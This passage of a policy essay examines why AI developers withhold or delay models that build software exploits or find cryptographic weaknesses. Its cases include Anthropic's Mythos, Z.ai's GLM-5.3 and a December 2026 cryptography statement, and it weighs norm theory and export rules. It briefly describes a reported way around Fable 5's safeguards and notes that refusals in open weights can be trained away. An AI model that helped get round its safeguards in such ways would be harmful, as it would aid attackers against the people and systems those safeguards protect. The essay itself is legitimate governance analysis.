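Withholding the model probably had more influence in the first few weeks, when few outsiders could test it. The programmer Simon Willison, who doesn't work for Anthropic, took the company's concern seriously on the first day, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Some of the better evidence that the presentation mattered comes from a critic, Lambert, who complains that exaggerated language about Mythos Preview spread to the federal government, which came to see the model as a cyber weapon. But Lambert is describing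 an impression, and the language appeared at the same time as the withholding, so their effects are hard to separate.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

The newest case involves cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Before publishing, the companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name any algorithm or reveal their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist future quantum computers.

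Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. Anthropic thus held back only when publication might have endangered someone, as one would expect if it was weighing the risk.

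On 30 November, after two weeks of rumours that AI had broken widely used encryption, Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. One described a theoretical attack and the other three supported the standards' security. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack posed no immediate threat.

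Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, revealed that AI companies had also made discoveries about cryptography already in use. It called them a significant threat and urged operators of the most sensitive networks to switch to post-quantum methods at once. In a separate notice that day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

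Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, said the discovery was new and valid but that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for moving the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadline was not optional. The White House shared the joint statement alongside a message from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, praising cooperation with the companies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an American official assuring people that they did not need to hoard food.

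Investors were harder to calm. Bitcoin relies on cryptographic signatures to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, and its price fell almost 14% on 3 December, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). It fell 29% in total, from a peak of $61,243 on 1 December to a low of $43,303 on 5 December. Cryptocurrencies as a whole lost $203 billion in 24 hours. Berkowitz explains in *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (2026) that falling prices forced traders who had borrowed money to sell. Bitcoin rose to nearly $44,700 when the joint statement came out, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

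Secrecy about the algorithms probably made the panic worse, because bitcoin owners could not find out whether the weaknesses affected them. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk. These methods protect most web traffic and card payments, and bitcoin's signatures use elliptic curves.

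The December announcement is backed by more than the companies' word. A British agency has vouched for the discovery, and both companies say they are moving their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. They would have little reason to hurry if they didn't believe their own warning, though both would have had to switch eventually.

### When a government asks for the restraint

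*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had been discussing the problem privately with the companies since the summer and had asked them to pause this line of work. One fear was that China might steal the work. Anthropic stopped in October, and Google effectively stopped in November, according to Reuters reporting summarised in *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026). OpenAI also paused.

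The NSA is considering requiring security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography and limiting commercial users' ability to search for weaknesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. It may also ask to review major findings before anyone publishes them.

VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without announcing it. Outsiders who see a developer hold back a model therefore can't assume that the developer chose to. Restraint at a government's request is good evidence that officials take the danger seriously, but weak evidence of the developer's motives.

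### Restraint as marketing

Calling a product too dangerous to sell is also a way to advertise its power. OpenAI and Anthropic both had reason to seek attention in the autumn, when they were preparing to sell shares to the public. On 1 September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company said it would soon release the model broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Investors could take the announcement as reassurance about safety and as proof of a technical lead.

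In February 2019, some researchers likewise accused OpenAI of a publicity stunt when it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version. OpenAI said people might use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It then released larger versions in stages. Two graduate students published a replica in August, and OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Machine-written spam and propaganda became common years later, with much better models.

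OpenAI did not yet sell its models in 2019, so withholding GPT-2 cost it almost no revenue and was a weak signal. OpenAI was also mostly forecasting the harms it feared. Mythos Preview, however, had already built working exploits when Anthropic withheld it, though the size of the resulting harm is still disputed.

The marketing charge fits the November rumours better. In *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything* (Walsh, 2026), published on 1 December, Paul Walsh complains that security teams wasted time investigating vague claims. He was right that the four papers had no practical consequences for current encryption, as Anthropic acknowledged. But the NSA disclosed the more serious discoveries a day later, so dismissing the whole subject as publicity would have been a mistake. The vagueness still did damage. The Information’s *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography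 Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes a trail of hints from employees on social media, which a boastful employee could post as easily as an honest one.

### Restraint as a bid for favourable rules

Anthropic warned in its April announcement that such capabilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". If legislators acted on that warning by restricting open-weight models, Anthropic would lose some competitors and could keep selling Mythos to approved customers. Lambert has accused the most prominent people voicing such fears of "fear mongering" about open models.

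Anthropic and OpenAI plainly stand to benefit from such rules, which is a good reason to prefer AISI's measurements to theirs. Their interest doesn't make the warning false, and GLM-5.3 confirmed it within five months.

This theory explains the December case poorly. The restrictions the NSA is considering would apply to American companies but not foreign ones, which is why the security expert Christopher Soghoian expects them to fail. The companies argued against slowing legitimate research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway. They may have been protecting their own research, but they were not asking for a rule that would hurt open-weight rivals.

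### Telling competitors what is possible

An announcement can help rivals even when it contains no technical details. Suppose a foreign laboratory could spend $10 million on a search that would certainly find any weakness in a common cipher. If the laboratory thinks there is a 5% chance that a weakness exists, the search is worthwhile only if finding one would be worth more than $200 million. If an announcement raises that estimate to 95%, finding one has to be worth only about $10.5 million. Real searches can miss a weakness that exists, but the announcement still makes them much more attractive.

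Announcing that a weakness exists while withholding the method helps defenders more in cryptography than in ordinary software. A bank can move to post-quantum methods without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, but Mozilla can't repair a flaw in Firefox until it knows where the flaw is. The announcement therefore gives the bank most of what it needs, while an attacker still has to find the weakness. However, data that spies copied before the bank switched will remain at risk.

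The announcement of Mythos Preview may also have encouraged other developers to train their models to build exploits. Z.ai probably didn't need the encouragement, because it was already rewarding its models for finding flaws.

### Evidence that would reveal the motive

Unannounced restraint is better evidence of a company's sincerity than announced restraint, because it brings no publicity. The companies kept the cryptography findings from the public for months, which is some evidence of sincerity, although the government also wanted secrecy.

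Knowing why a developer ends its restraint would help outsiders judge whether it was sincere. A developer could publish its conditions for release in advance, such as a minimum test score for its safeguards or a number of completed repairs, and let an outside tester check whether it met them. If it released the model as soon as a rival did, with the conditions unmet, the restraint would look like a commercial tactic. Anthropic released Fable 5 with new safeguards after nine weeks. The company might have needed that long to build them, or it might have held the model back for publicity.

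The strongest evidence would be financial. Sales forecasts from before the April decision would show how much revenue Anthropic expected to lose, and records of its spare computing capacity would show whether it could have served the general public. If it could not, the refusal cost it much less. An estimate of lost sales would be more believable in a share prospectus than in a blog post, because a company that sells shares to the public can face lawsuits for misleading investors.

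## Whether partial restraint can grow into a norm

Other developers may copy a company's restraint whatever its motives. Some norms that now bind most governments began with one or two countries acting alone, not always for noble reasons. Supporters of partial restraint on hacking hope it will spread the same way, until respectable companies no longer consider publishing a model that builds exploits.

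### From a few to the many

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, a few committed people, called norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments to adopt it. Many norms never get past this stage. Once enough governments have agreed, the norm passes a tipping point and spreads mostly by imitation, because leaders want other countries to see them as legitimate and want to think well of themselves. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

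Women's suffrage took a long time to become an international norm. Twenty countries adopted it between the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 and 1930, all under strong pressure from campaigners at home. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, some without such pressure. New Zealand, Australia and Finland adopted it first, ten to twenty years before the United States and Britain, so a norm can start outside the great powers. But a norm about AI models that can hack would have to form much faster, because open-weight models catch up with restricted ones within months.

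Finnemore and Sikkink also ask whether the critical states have joined, meaning those without which the norm can't achieve its purpose. A country that neither made nor used landmines wasn't critical to banning them. Every developer that could publish an exploit-building model is critical to a norm against publishing such models.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that whether a behavior spreads through a group can depend on a single member. Suppose each of eight developers will hold back once a certain number of others do, and these thresholds run from 0 to 7. The developer with a threshold of 0 holds back first, the one with a threshold of 1 follows, and eventually all eight hold back. If the second developer's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first holds back, even though the group's attitudes are almost the same.

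### What a violation does to a norm

A norm can survive violations, depending on how the violator and others respond afterwards. Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of norms in how people justify their actions. For example, the United States explained why it felt compelled to keep using landmines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do if it had seen no norm against them. Finnemore and Hollis (2016), in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*, add that a norm's meaning changes as people apply it to new situations. If others accept a violator's excuse, it can therefore become a permanent exception to the norm.

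In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price argues that the taboo survived repeated violations, partly because violators tended to deny them or present them as exceptions. The 1899 Hague Declaration banned shells designed to spread poison gas before armies had any worth using, but armies then used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. Governments renewed the ban in 1925. Germany and the Western Allies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, but Italy had used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s.

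How other governments respond to violations also matters. They did little about Iraq's gas attacks on Iran, and Iraq went on to gas its own Kurdish citizens at Halabja in 1988. After a sarin attack near Damascus in 2013, outside pressure made Syria join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up the stockpile it declared. But international investigators found that Syria's government later used chemical weapons again.

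Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation can't fully explain this, because the United States also held back against enemies that had no nuclear weapons, as in Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. The long record strengthens the norm, but it also means nobody knows how well the norm would survive a violation. Tannenwald also notes that horror at nuclear weapons can make other very destructive weapons seem acceptable. A taboo on exploit-building models could likewise make cheaper models look harmless, even though Chinese hackers have broken into many organisations using cheap models and known flaws.

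The aversion may also be shallower than it looks. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans how they would destroy a terrorist laboratory. Fewer than a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when a conventional one was equally likely to work, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work. If people drop a taboo once the forbidden weapon has a clear advantage, a taboo on models that can hack would be hard to sustain, because defenders and attackers both find them very useful.

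### Biological weapons after 1969

President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons on 25 November 1969 is the most encouraging precedent for acting alone. The United States destroyed its stockpile without waiting for other countries to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force three years later.

Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons was not the only cause of the treaty that followed, since Britain had proposed one a few months before his announcement. The United States also gave up fairly little. American officials doubted that biological weapons were much use on a battlefield, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. A cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly have helped poorer countries. A developer that gave up exploit-building, by contrast, would lose something its customers want.

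The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme in secret. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the military's role until 1992. Ken Alibek, who had helped run the programme, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The treaty provided no routine inspections, and one country's restraint may not persuade a rival that can't check it.

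On Finnemore and Sikkink's view, Soviet officials' lies are evidence that the norm against biological weapons existed, because the officials thought they had something to hide. The norm did not stop them from building the weapons, but it was still worth having because the Soviet Union kept its weapons to itself. The norm could therefore survive one large violator for twenty years. By contrast, a developer that publishes an exploit-building model gives it to everyone, and the most other developers can then do is hold back the next, stronger generation.

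### The Cybersecurity Tech Accord

Technology companies have already tried to create a norm about cyberattacks. Led by Microsoft, 34 of them announced the Cybersecurity Tech Accord on 17 April 2018. They pledged to protect customers everywhere and not to help governments launch cyberattacks against innocent citizens and businesses. Facebook, Cisco, Oracle, Nokia and SAP were among the first to sign, but Google, Apple and Amazon were not, and neither was any Chinese or Russian company. The group later grew to more than 150 members.

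It is hard to find an attack the pledge prevented. Most of the signatories sold ordinary software, network equipment or defensive products, so they gave up little by promising not to attack anyone. They set no penalty for breaking the promise, and a government can always dispute whether its target is innocent. The group had more success with easier tasks. Many members published policies for handling reports of security flaws, and in 2023 the group issued principles against companies that hack for hire.

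Finnemore and Hollis had criticised this approach two years before the accord. They thought promoters of cyber norms put too much effort into what a norm should require, as if writing it down made it real, and too little into how people come to accept it.

In 2015, China and the United States promised not to steal business secrets by hacking. The security firm FireEye saw far fewer Chinese break-ins by mid-2016, but the decline had begun before the deal. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

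### Spyware sellers that turn customers away

The spyware trade resembles the AI industry more closely, because some sellers vet their customers less strictly than others. NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the phone-hacking program Pegasus, says it sells only to governments. In 2021 it reported having rejected more than $300 million of business on human rights grounds. Researchers still kept finding Pegasus on the phones of journalists and activists. NSO's approved customers chose the targets, so vetting customers did not prevent the abuse.

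A rival, Paragon, presented itself as the responsible alternative and said it sold only to democracies. In January 2025, WhatsApp said that Paragon's spyware had targeted about 90 people, including journalists. Paragon ended its contracts with Italy soon afterwards. A government that one seller rejects can try another, such as Intellexa. Researchers have linked Intellexa's Predator spyware to customers in Egypt and elsewhere.

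Governments put more pressure on the spyware trade than the sellers' own restraint did. In November 2021 the United States restricted exports of American technology to NSO, which then struggled with its debts. In 2023 President Biden limited federal agencies' use of commercial spyware, and a group of allied governments pledged to counter its misuse. But demand remained, and in 2025 the American immigration agency ICE revived a contract with Paragon.

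If a norm is forming around spyware, it is only against spying on journalists and political opponents. Governments still buy spyware, and companies still make it.

### Two weeks of waiting for GLM-5.3

The best evidence that restraint on AI hacking is spreading comes from Z.ai, because it competes with the companies it would be imitating. When it launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, Z.ai wrote that the model's skills could help defenders but also created "clear dual-use risks" (Knight, 2026, *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here*). Z.ai said it would therefore let selected security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings before anyone could download the weights.

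Z.ai also offered defenders some help at the same time. It opened OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, and invited maintainers of open-source software to have a GLM model check their projects. It also published a list of 2,436 flaws that it said its models had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek.

The hold covered less than the announcement might suggest. The public could already use GLM-5.3 through subscriptions starting at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, although Z.ai said it kept sensitive exploit features for vetted partners. The article also lists the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, as already released, while the full model's were still to come. Z.ai's main table of cyber scores covers only the full model, so it doesn't show how dangerous the smaller one is.

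Z.ai announced the release of the full weights on the evening of 28 August and said it had added two weeks of safety evaluation, according to ITHome's report on *GLM-5.3*. Any problems the partners may have found did not delay the release further. The Italian technology firm noze dates the files to 25 August in its article on *GLM-5.3*, which would put the release three days earlier.

The licence also requires companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review set by Z.ai before selling access to the model. Nearly everyone else can use, alter and resell it freely. The clause therefore covers Amazon and Microsoft but not a criminal who rents a few servers, and it may be aimed more at large competitors than at misuse. GLM-5.3-Flash, which has no such clause, had been downloaded nearly five times as often as the full model by 2 September.

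Moonshot had made a similar delay a month earlier without giving safety as the reason. It uploaded Kimi K3's weights 11 days after releasing the model, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). The delay for GLM-5.3 was 11 or 14 days. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly justify such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai had been less strict in June, when it published GLM-5.2 with safeguards that CAISI found allowed help with building exploits.

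So Z.ai's explanation was newer than its behaviour. The explanation still matters, because Finnemore and Sikkink separate whether a norm exists from whether it changes what people do. By explaining the delay, Z.ai accepted that publishing a model that is strong at hacking needs a justification.

### A norm, fear of regulation or good publicity

Z.ai had other reasons to look careful. In early July, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to The Wire China (2026). Chinese scholars were also proposing rules. One, Huang Li, wanted to forbid publishing any model whose weights could be used to find vulnerabilities in computer systems, a rule that would clearly cover GLM-5.3. A two-week delay was an easy way to show officials that companies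 could manage the risk themselves.

Fear of regulation doesn't explain all of this restraint. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that Beijing did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Moonshot was not among the companies Reuters named, yet it later removed cyber material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. It must have done so before it finished training the model, so China's October draft export controls probably came too late to be the cause.

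Reputation is at least as plausible a motive. Li Zixuan, a senior manager at Z.ai, said in 2025 that publishing weights makes a company famous and brings in business, and that American customers would not trust a closed service from a Chinese company. A company that relies on foreigners' trust gains by looking responsible. Z.ai also needed the business. On the day of the launch, a Bloomberg analyst described its finances as "completely unsustainable".

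Little evidence suggests that people at Z.ai think publishing such models is wrong. One of its senior engineers told Cheung and Wang in July that releasing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China's security with them and the United States already has stronger models. Someone who had absorbed a taboo against publishing such models would not talk this way, though the engineer spoke before GLM-5.3 and may not represent the company.

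A concern for reputation doesn't rule out a norm, though. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, advises people who promote norms to use others' desire for a good reputation. Waiting could improve Z.ai's reputation only if customers, officials or other developers thought that waiting was right. Z.ai was probably responding to a weak norm that it did not fully share, which is roughly what Finnemore and Sikkink would expect of an early imitator.

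Moonshot's filtering is stronger evidence. It made the product measurably worse at a skill that some customers want, and Moonshot stated a general aim of not pushing hacking ability beyond the existing frontier. If a Chinese developer stopped publishing weights altogether, the decision would be harder to interpret because the motive could be commercial. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that Moonshot's marketing team preferred closed models because they bring in more revenue, and Alibaba already keeps some of its best models closed and sells access to them.

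Chinese critics of weak safeguards may be more persuasive advocates for restraint than Anthropic or OpenAI, since they don't sell rival models. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. Concordia AI also highlighted Z.ai's staged release in September and Moonshot's cuts in October.

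### What other publishers of open weights do

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, July 2025) found no common standard for deciding when a model is safe to publish, so one company could freely release a model that another considered too dangerous. Companies' release practices still vary.

| Developer | Step taken on hacking | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Held GLM-5.3's weights for up to two weeks of testing | Did not extend the hold |
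| Moonshot | Removed cyber material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training | Measured the effect with its own test |
| OpenAI | Tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking before publishing it | Did so in 2025, with a much weaker model |
| Meta | Set its own cyber risk thresholds | Published no assessment of Llama 4 against them |
| Mistral | Published tools for filtering requests | Had published no framework for testing capabilities by July 2025 |
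| Amazon | Set a threshold for help with finding and exploiting new flaws | Decides for itself whether a model has crossed it |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | Presented no tests comparable to OpenAI's in 2025 | Publish some of the strongest open models |

Amazon's framework could restrict Amazon more than Z.ai's delay restricted Z.ai. Amazon has promised not to deploy a model above its threshold without appropriate safeguards. Under a strict reading, that promise would stop Amazon from releasing the weights of a model like GLM-5.3, because nobody has found safeguards that reliably last once weights are public. A looser reading might accept a model's trained refusals as a safeguard, even though anyone who buys computing time can train them away.

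Whether a developer signed a pledge has been a poor guide to what it does. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Amazon, Meta, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), promised to set risk thresholds and not to deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign, but Moonshot's cut involved the largest sacrifice of any developer in the table.

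Whether the norm reaches a tipping point that protects anyone depends most on DeepSeek, because attackers already favour its cheap models and can use them in place of Moonshot's.

### Why hacking makes a difficult taboo

Successful taboos tend to have a clear line. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking to each other, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. A nuclear explosion is also hard to mistake for anything else. A model's hacking skill, by contrast, rises gradually, and Amazon and Meta have drawn their lines in very different places.

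A norm also depends on people being able to detect violations. Finnemore and Hollis describe how hackers can make an attack look like someone else's work, so an accused government can always say it was framed. Russia denied organising the 2007 attacks on Estonia, and North Korea denied hacking Sony Pictures. A rule about using AI in attacks would therefore be hard to police. Publishing weights is much easier to detect, because the developer puts its name on the model and advertises it. But secretly supplying a model to an intelligence service is as hard to detect as the Soviet weapons programme was.

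Software does not disgust people the way gas and disease do. A new norm also has to compete with the standards people already hold, and many engineers admire openness. Knight quotes Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the web company Vercel, who expected GLM-5.3 to be "a boon for defensive security work". Nvidia had recently announced an alliance to promote open AI for cybersecurity. Lawfare reports that when American officials discussed sanctions and other limits on Chinese models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

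Partial restraint is also more likely to grow into a norm if the forbidden thing has few legitimate uses. Anthrax bombs have almost none, and the Biological Weapons Convention can exempt vaccine research without losing its purpose. But security testers routinely write exploits, so an exemption for legitimate work would cover much of what a hacking model does.

### A rule about waiting

A ban on helping to attack hospitals would draw on more disgust than a ban on building exploits. It would resemble the spyware norm, which concerns the victims rather than the product. Developers can apply such a ban to models they host, but not to weights that other people run.

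A rule about how developers release weights looks more promising. Before releasing the weights of a model that builds exploits better than any already public, a developer would let outsiders test it with its refusals removed and would publish the results. The developer would then give defenders access for a fixed time, perhaps 90 days, before letting everyone else download the model.

Many people who value open software already accept the 90-day convention for reporting flaws, so they could follow the rule without choosing between openness and safety. Finnemore and Hollis stress that a norm affects only people who identify with the group it applies to. Open-weight developers are more likely to see themselves as part of the security community than as followers of Anthropic. Anyone could also spot a violation by comparing two dates.

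Z.ai's two-week wait would have been too short for the 72-day repair in the earlier example. A 90-day wait would cover that repair, but not the 148-day repair with a slower maintainer.

If Z.ai had waited 90 days after launching GLM-5.3 to publish the weights, it would have published them on 12 November, eight days after Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai could have sold access through its own service in the meantime, but it would have lost most of its time as the leading publisher of open weights. A rival that ignored the rule would gain the attention that Z.ai gave up, and once the rival had published, other developers whose models were no better could stop waiting too.

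Still, this rule would survive a violation better than a ban would. If one developer skipped the wait, defenders would lose up to three months, but the next developer with a stronger model could still help them by waiting. Under a ban, developers would have to hold back each stronger model indefinitely, with nothing to gain once a rival had published an equally strong one.

Developers would also have to agree on a test, since each could otherwise choose one that its model does badly on. The British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3 together before Moonshot published its weights, so outside testing can fit into even a short delay. Chinese developers might not want foreign governments to decide when they can publish, but the American and Chinese governments could recognise each other's tests. According to a Lawfare essay, neither government will probably be happy with powerful hacking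 models in everyone's hands.

Besides persuasion, Finnemore and Hollis (2016) list incentives and socialisation as tools for spreading a norm. Hugging Face could provide some of both by showing on each model's page whether the developer had arranged an outside test and how long it had waited before releasing the weights. Developers could upload their weights elsewhere, but they would lose some of the audience they publish for.

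## Rules meant to bind developers who do not restrain themselves

Developers can ignore Hugging Face's labels if they don't need its audience, and nothing forces them to observe a voluntary wait. Governments can try to make these developers hold back. They can instead put duties on the companies that host the models and the people who run them, or they can make computer systems harder to break into, accepting that the models will spread.

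The table shows what the main rules and proposals could do about open-weight models at the start of December 2026.

| Rule | Weights already public | Next release |
|---|---|---|
| White House review framework | No effect | No effect, since it reportedly exempts open models |
| US export controls on models | No effect | No effect under current rules |
| EU AI Act | Penalties for the developer, but copies remain | Testing and risk reduction if offered in the EU |
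| China's draft export controls | Exempt | Simplified licence for listed technologies |
| US bans on official use of Chinese models | Keep them off government systems | Same |
| US limits on renting chips to Chinese companies | No effect | Could slow training |
| Duties on hosts and clouds (mostly proposals) | Could make the models harder to use | Same |

### American rules for American models

President Trump signed an executive order on catastrophic AI risks on 2 June, and the White House then drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models' cyber risk. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the plan who said it would not apply to open-weight models. The article appeared on 5 August, when open models seemed safely behind, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 nine days later.

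The White House finalised the framework that month but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. No public announcement since has extended it to open models. The large companies had seen the rules in a preview, but Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed it.

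The government had used a much blunter tool in June. On the 12th, three days after Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

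The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood that officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could do the same. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) traces the warning to an Amazon researcher, whose finding reached officials through Amazon's chief executive. Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations on 26 June. It lifted the limits on both models four days later, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

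The directive's legal basis was shaky. Commerce probably relied on a 2018 law that lets it tell a company privately that it needs a licence, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Commerce regularly sends chip companies such letters about particular customers, but it had never issued one this broad. Export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. But a customer who uses Fable 5 never receives its weights, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points to recent regulations suggesting that such use is not a release.

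American export controls have not covered published weights, even though anyone who downloads an open-weight model receives its weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 rule that put some closed models' weights under export control but excluded any that a developer had made public. The practical reason, according to Reddie, is that nobody can contain a model's spread after publication. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

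For 18 days in June, the public couldn't use Fable 5, a model with unusually strong safeguards. That same month, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which didn't refuse any of SaferAI's hacking tasks, and no American rule applied to it.

### Europe's duties and China's draft

The European Union's AI Act covers open-weight models much more directly. It applies to any general-purpose model offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Free and open models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk", in which case their developers must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to withdraw a model, though people who have already downloaded it would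 keep their copies.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, times the number of tokens it trains on. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. A model with 700 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token and trains on 28 trillion tokens needs about 6.7 × 10^24 calculations, which is below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model, but it has to notice the danger first. The threshold is also a poor guide to hacking skill, since Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 through post-training alone.

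A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act, and lists cyber offence among four risks that they must assess. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. Meta refused, and the first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. The Act still binds companies that don't sign. A release by one developer can loosen the duties of others, because a signatory need not follow the code's commitment to protect weights from theft if its model is less capable than one that anyone can download.

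China has the most influence over the next release, because the strongest open-weight hacking models are Chinese. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, so the controls would not apply to GLM-5.3. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

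A licence requirement would let Chinese officials examine a listed model before its weights left the country. They could require a cyber test, or they could use the licence only to protect Chinese technology from competitors. The draft seems to have both purposes, since the commerce ministry gives preventing misuse as one of its aims. According to The Next Web, Stanford's Graham Webster finds that China's existing rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic hacking.

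Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft came out. A simplified licence could easily become a formality.

### American action against Chinese models

The American government seemed certain in July to add more Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). Americans need a licence to export controlled technology to a company on that list. By mid-October the government had not added any after the accusations of copying American models, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

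A listing probably would not have kept the models from attackers, because it limits what a company can buy from Americans but does not stop the company from giving its models away. Z.ai was already on the list when it made GLM-5.3.

The Treasury secretary has also said that sanctions are "on the table". Sharma (2026) explains in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the limits Congress has enacted apply only to the government's own purchasing. For example, in the annual defence bill of December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful. The main American sanctions law exempts information and informational materials, and in 2020 a judge relied on that exemption when blocking part of the first attempt to ban TikTok. No court has decided whether model weights qualify for the exemption.

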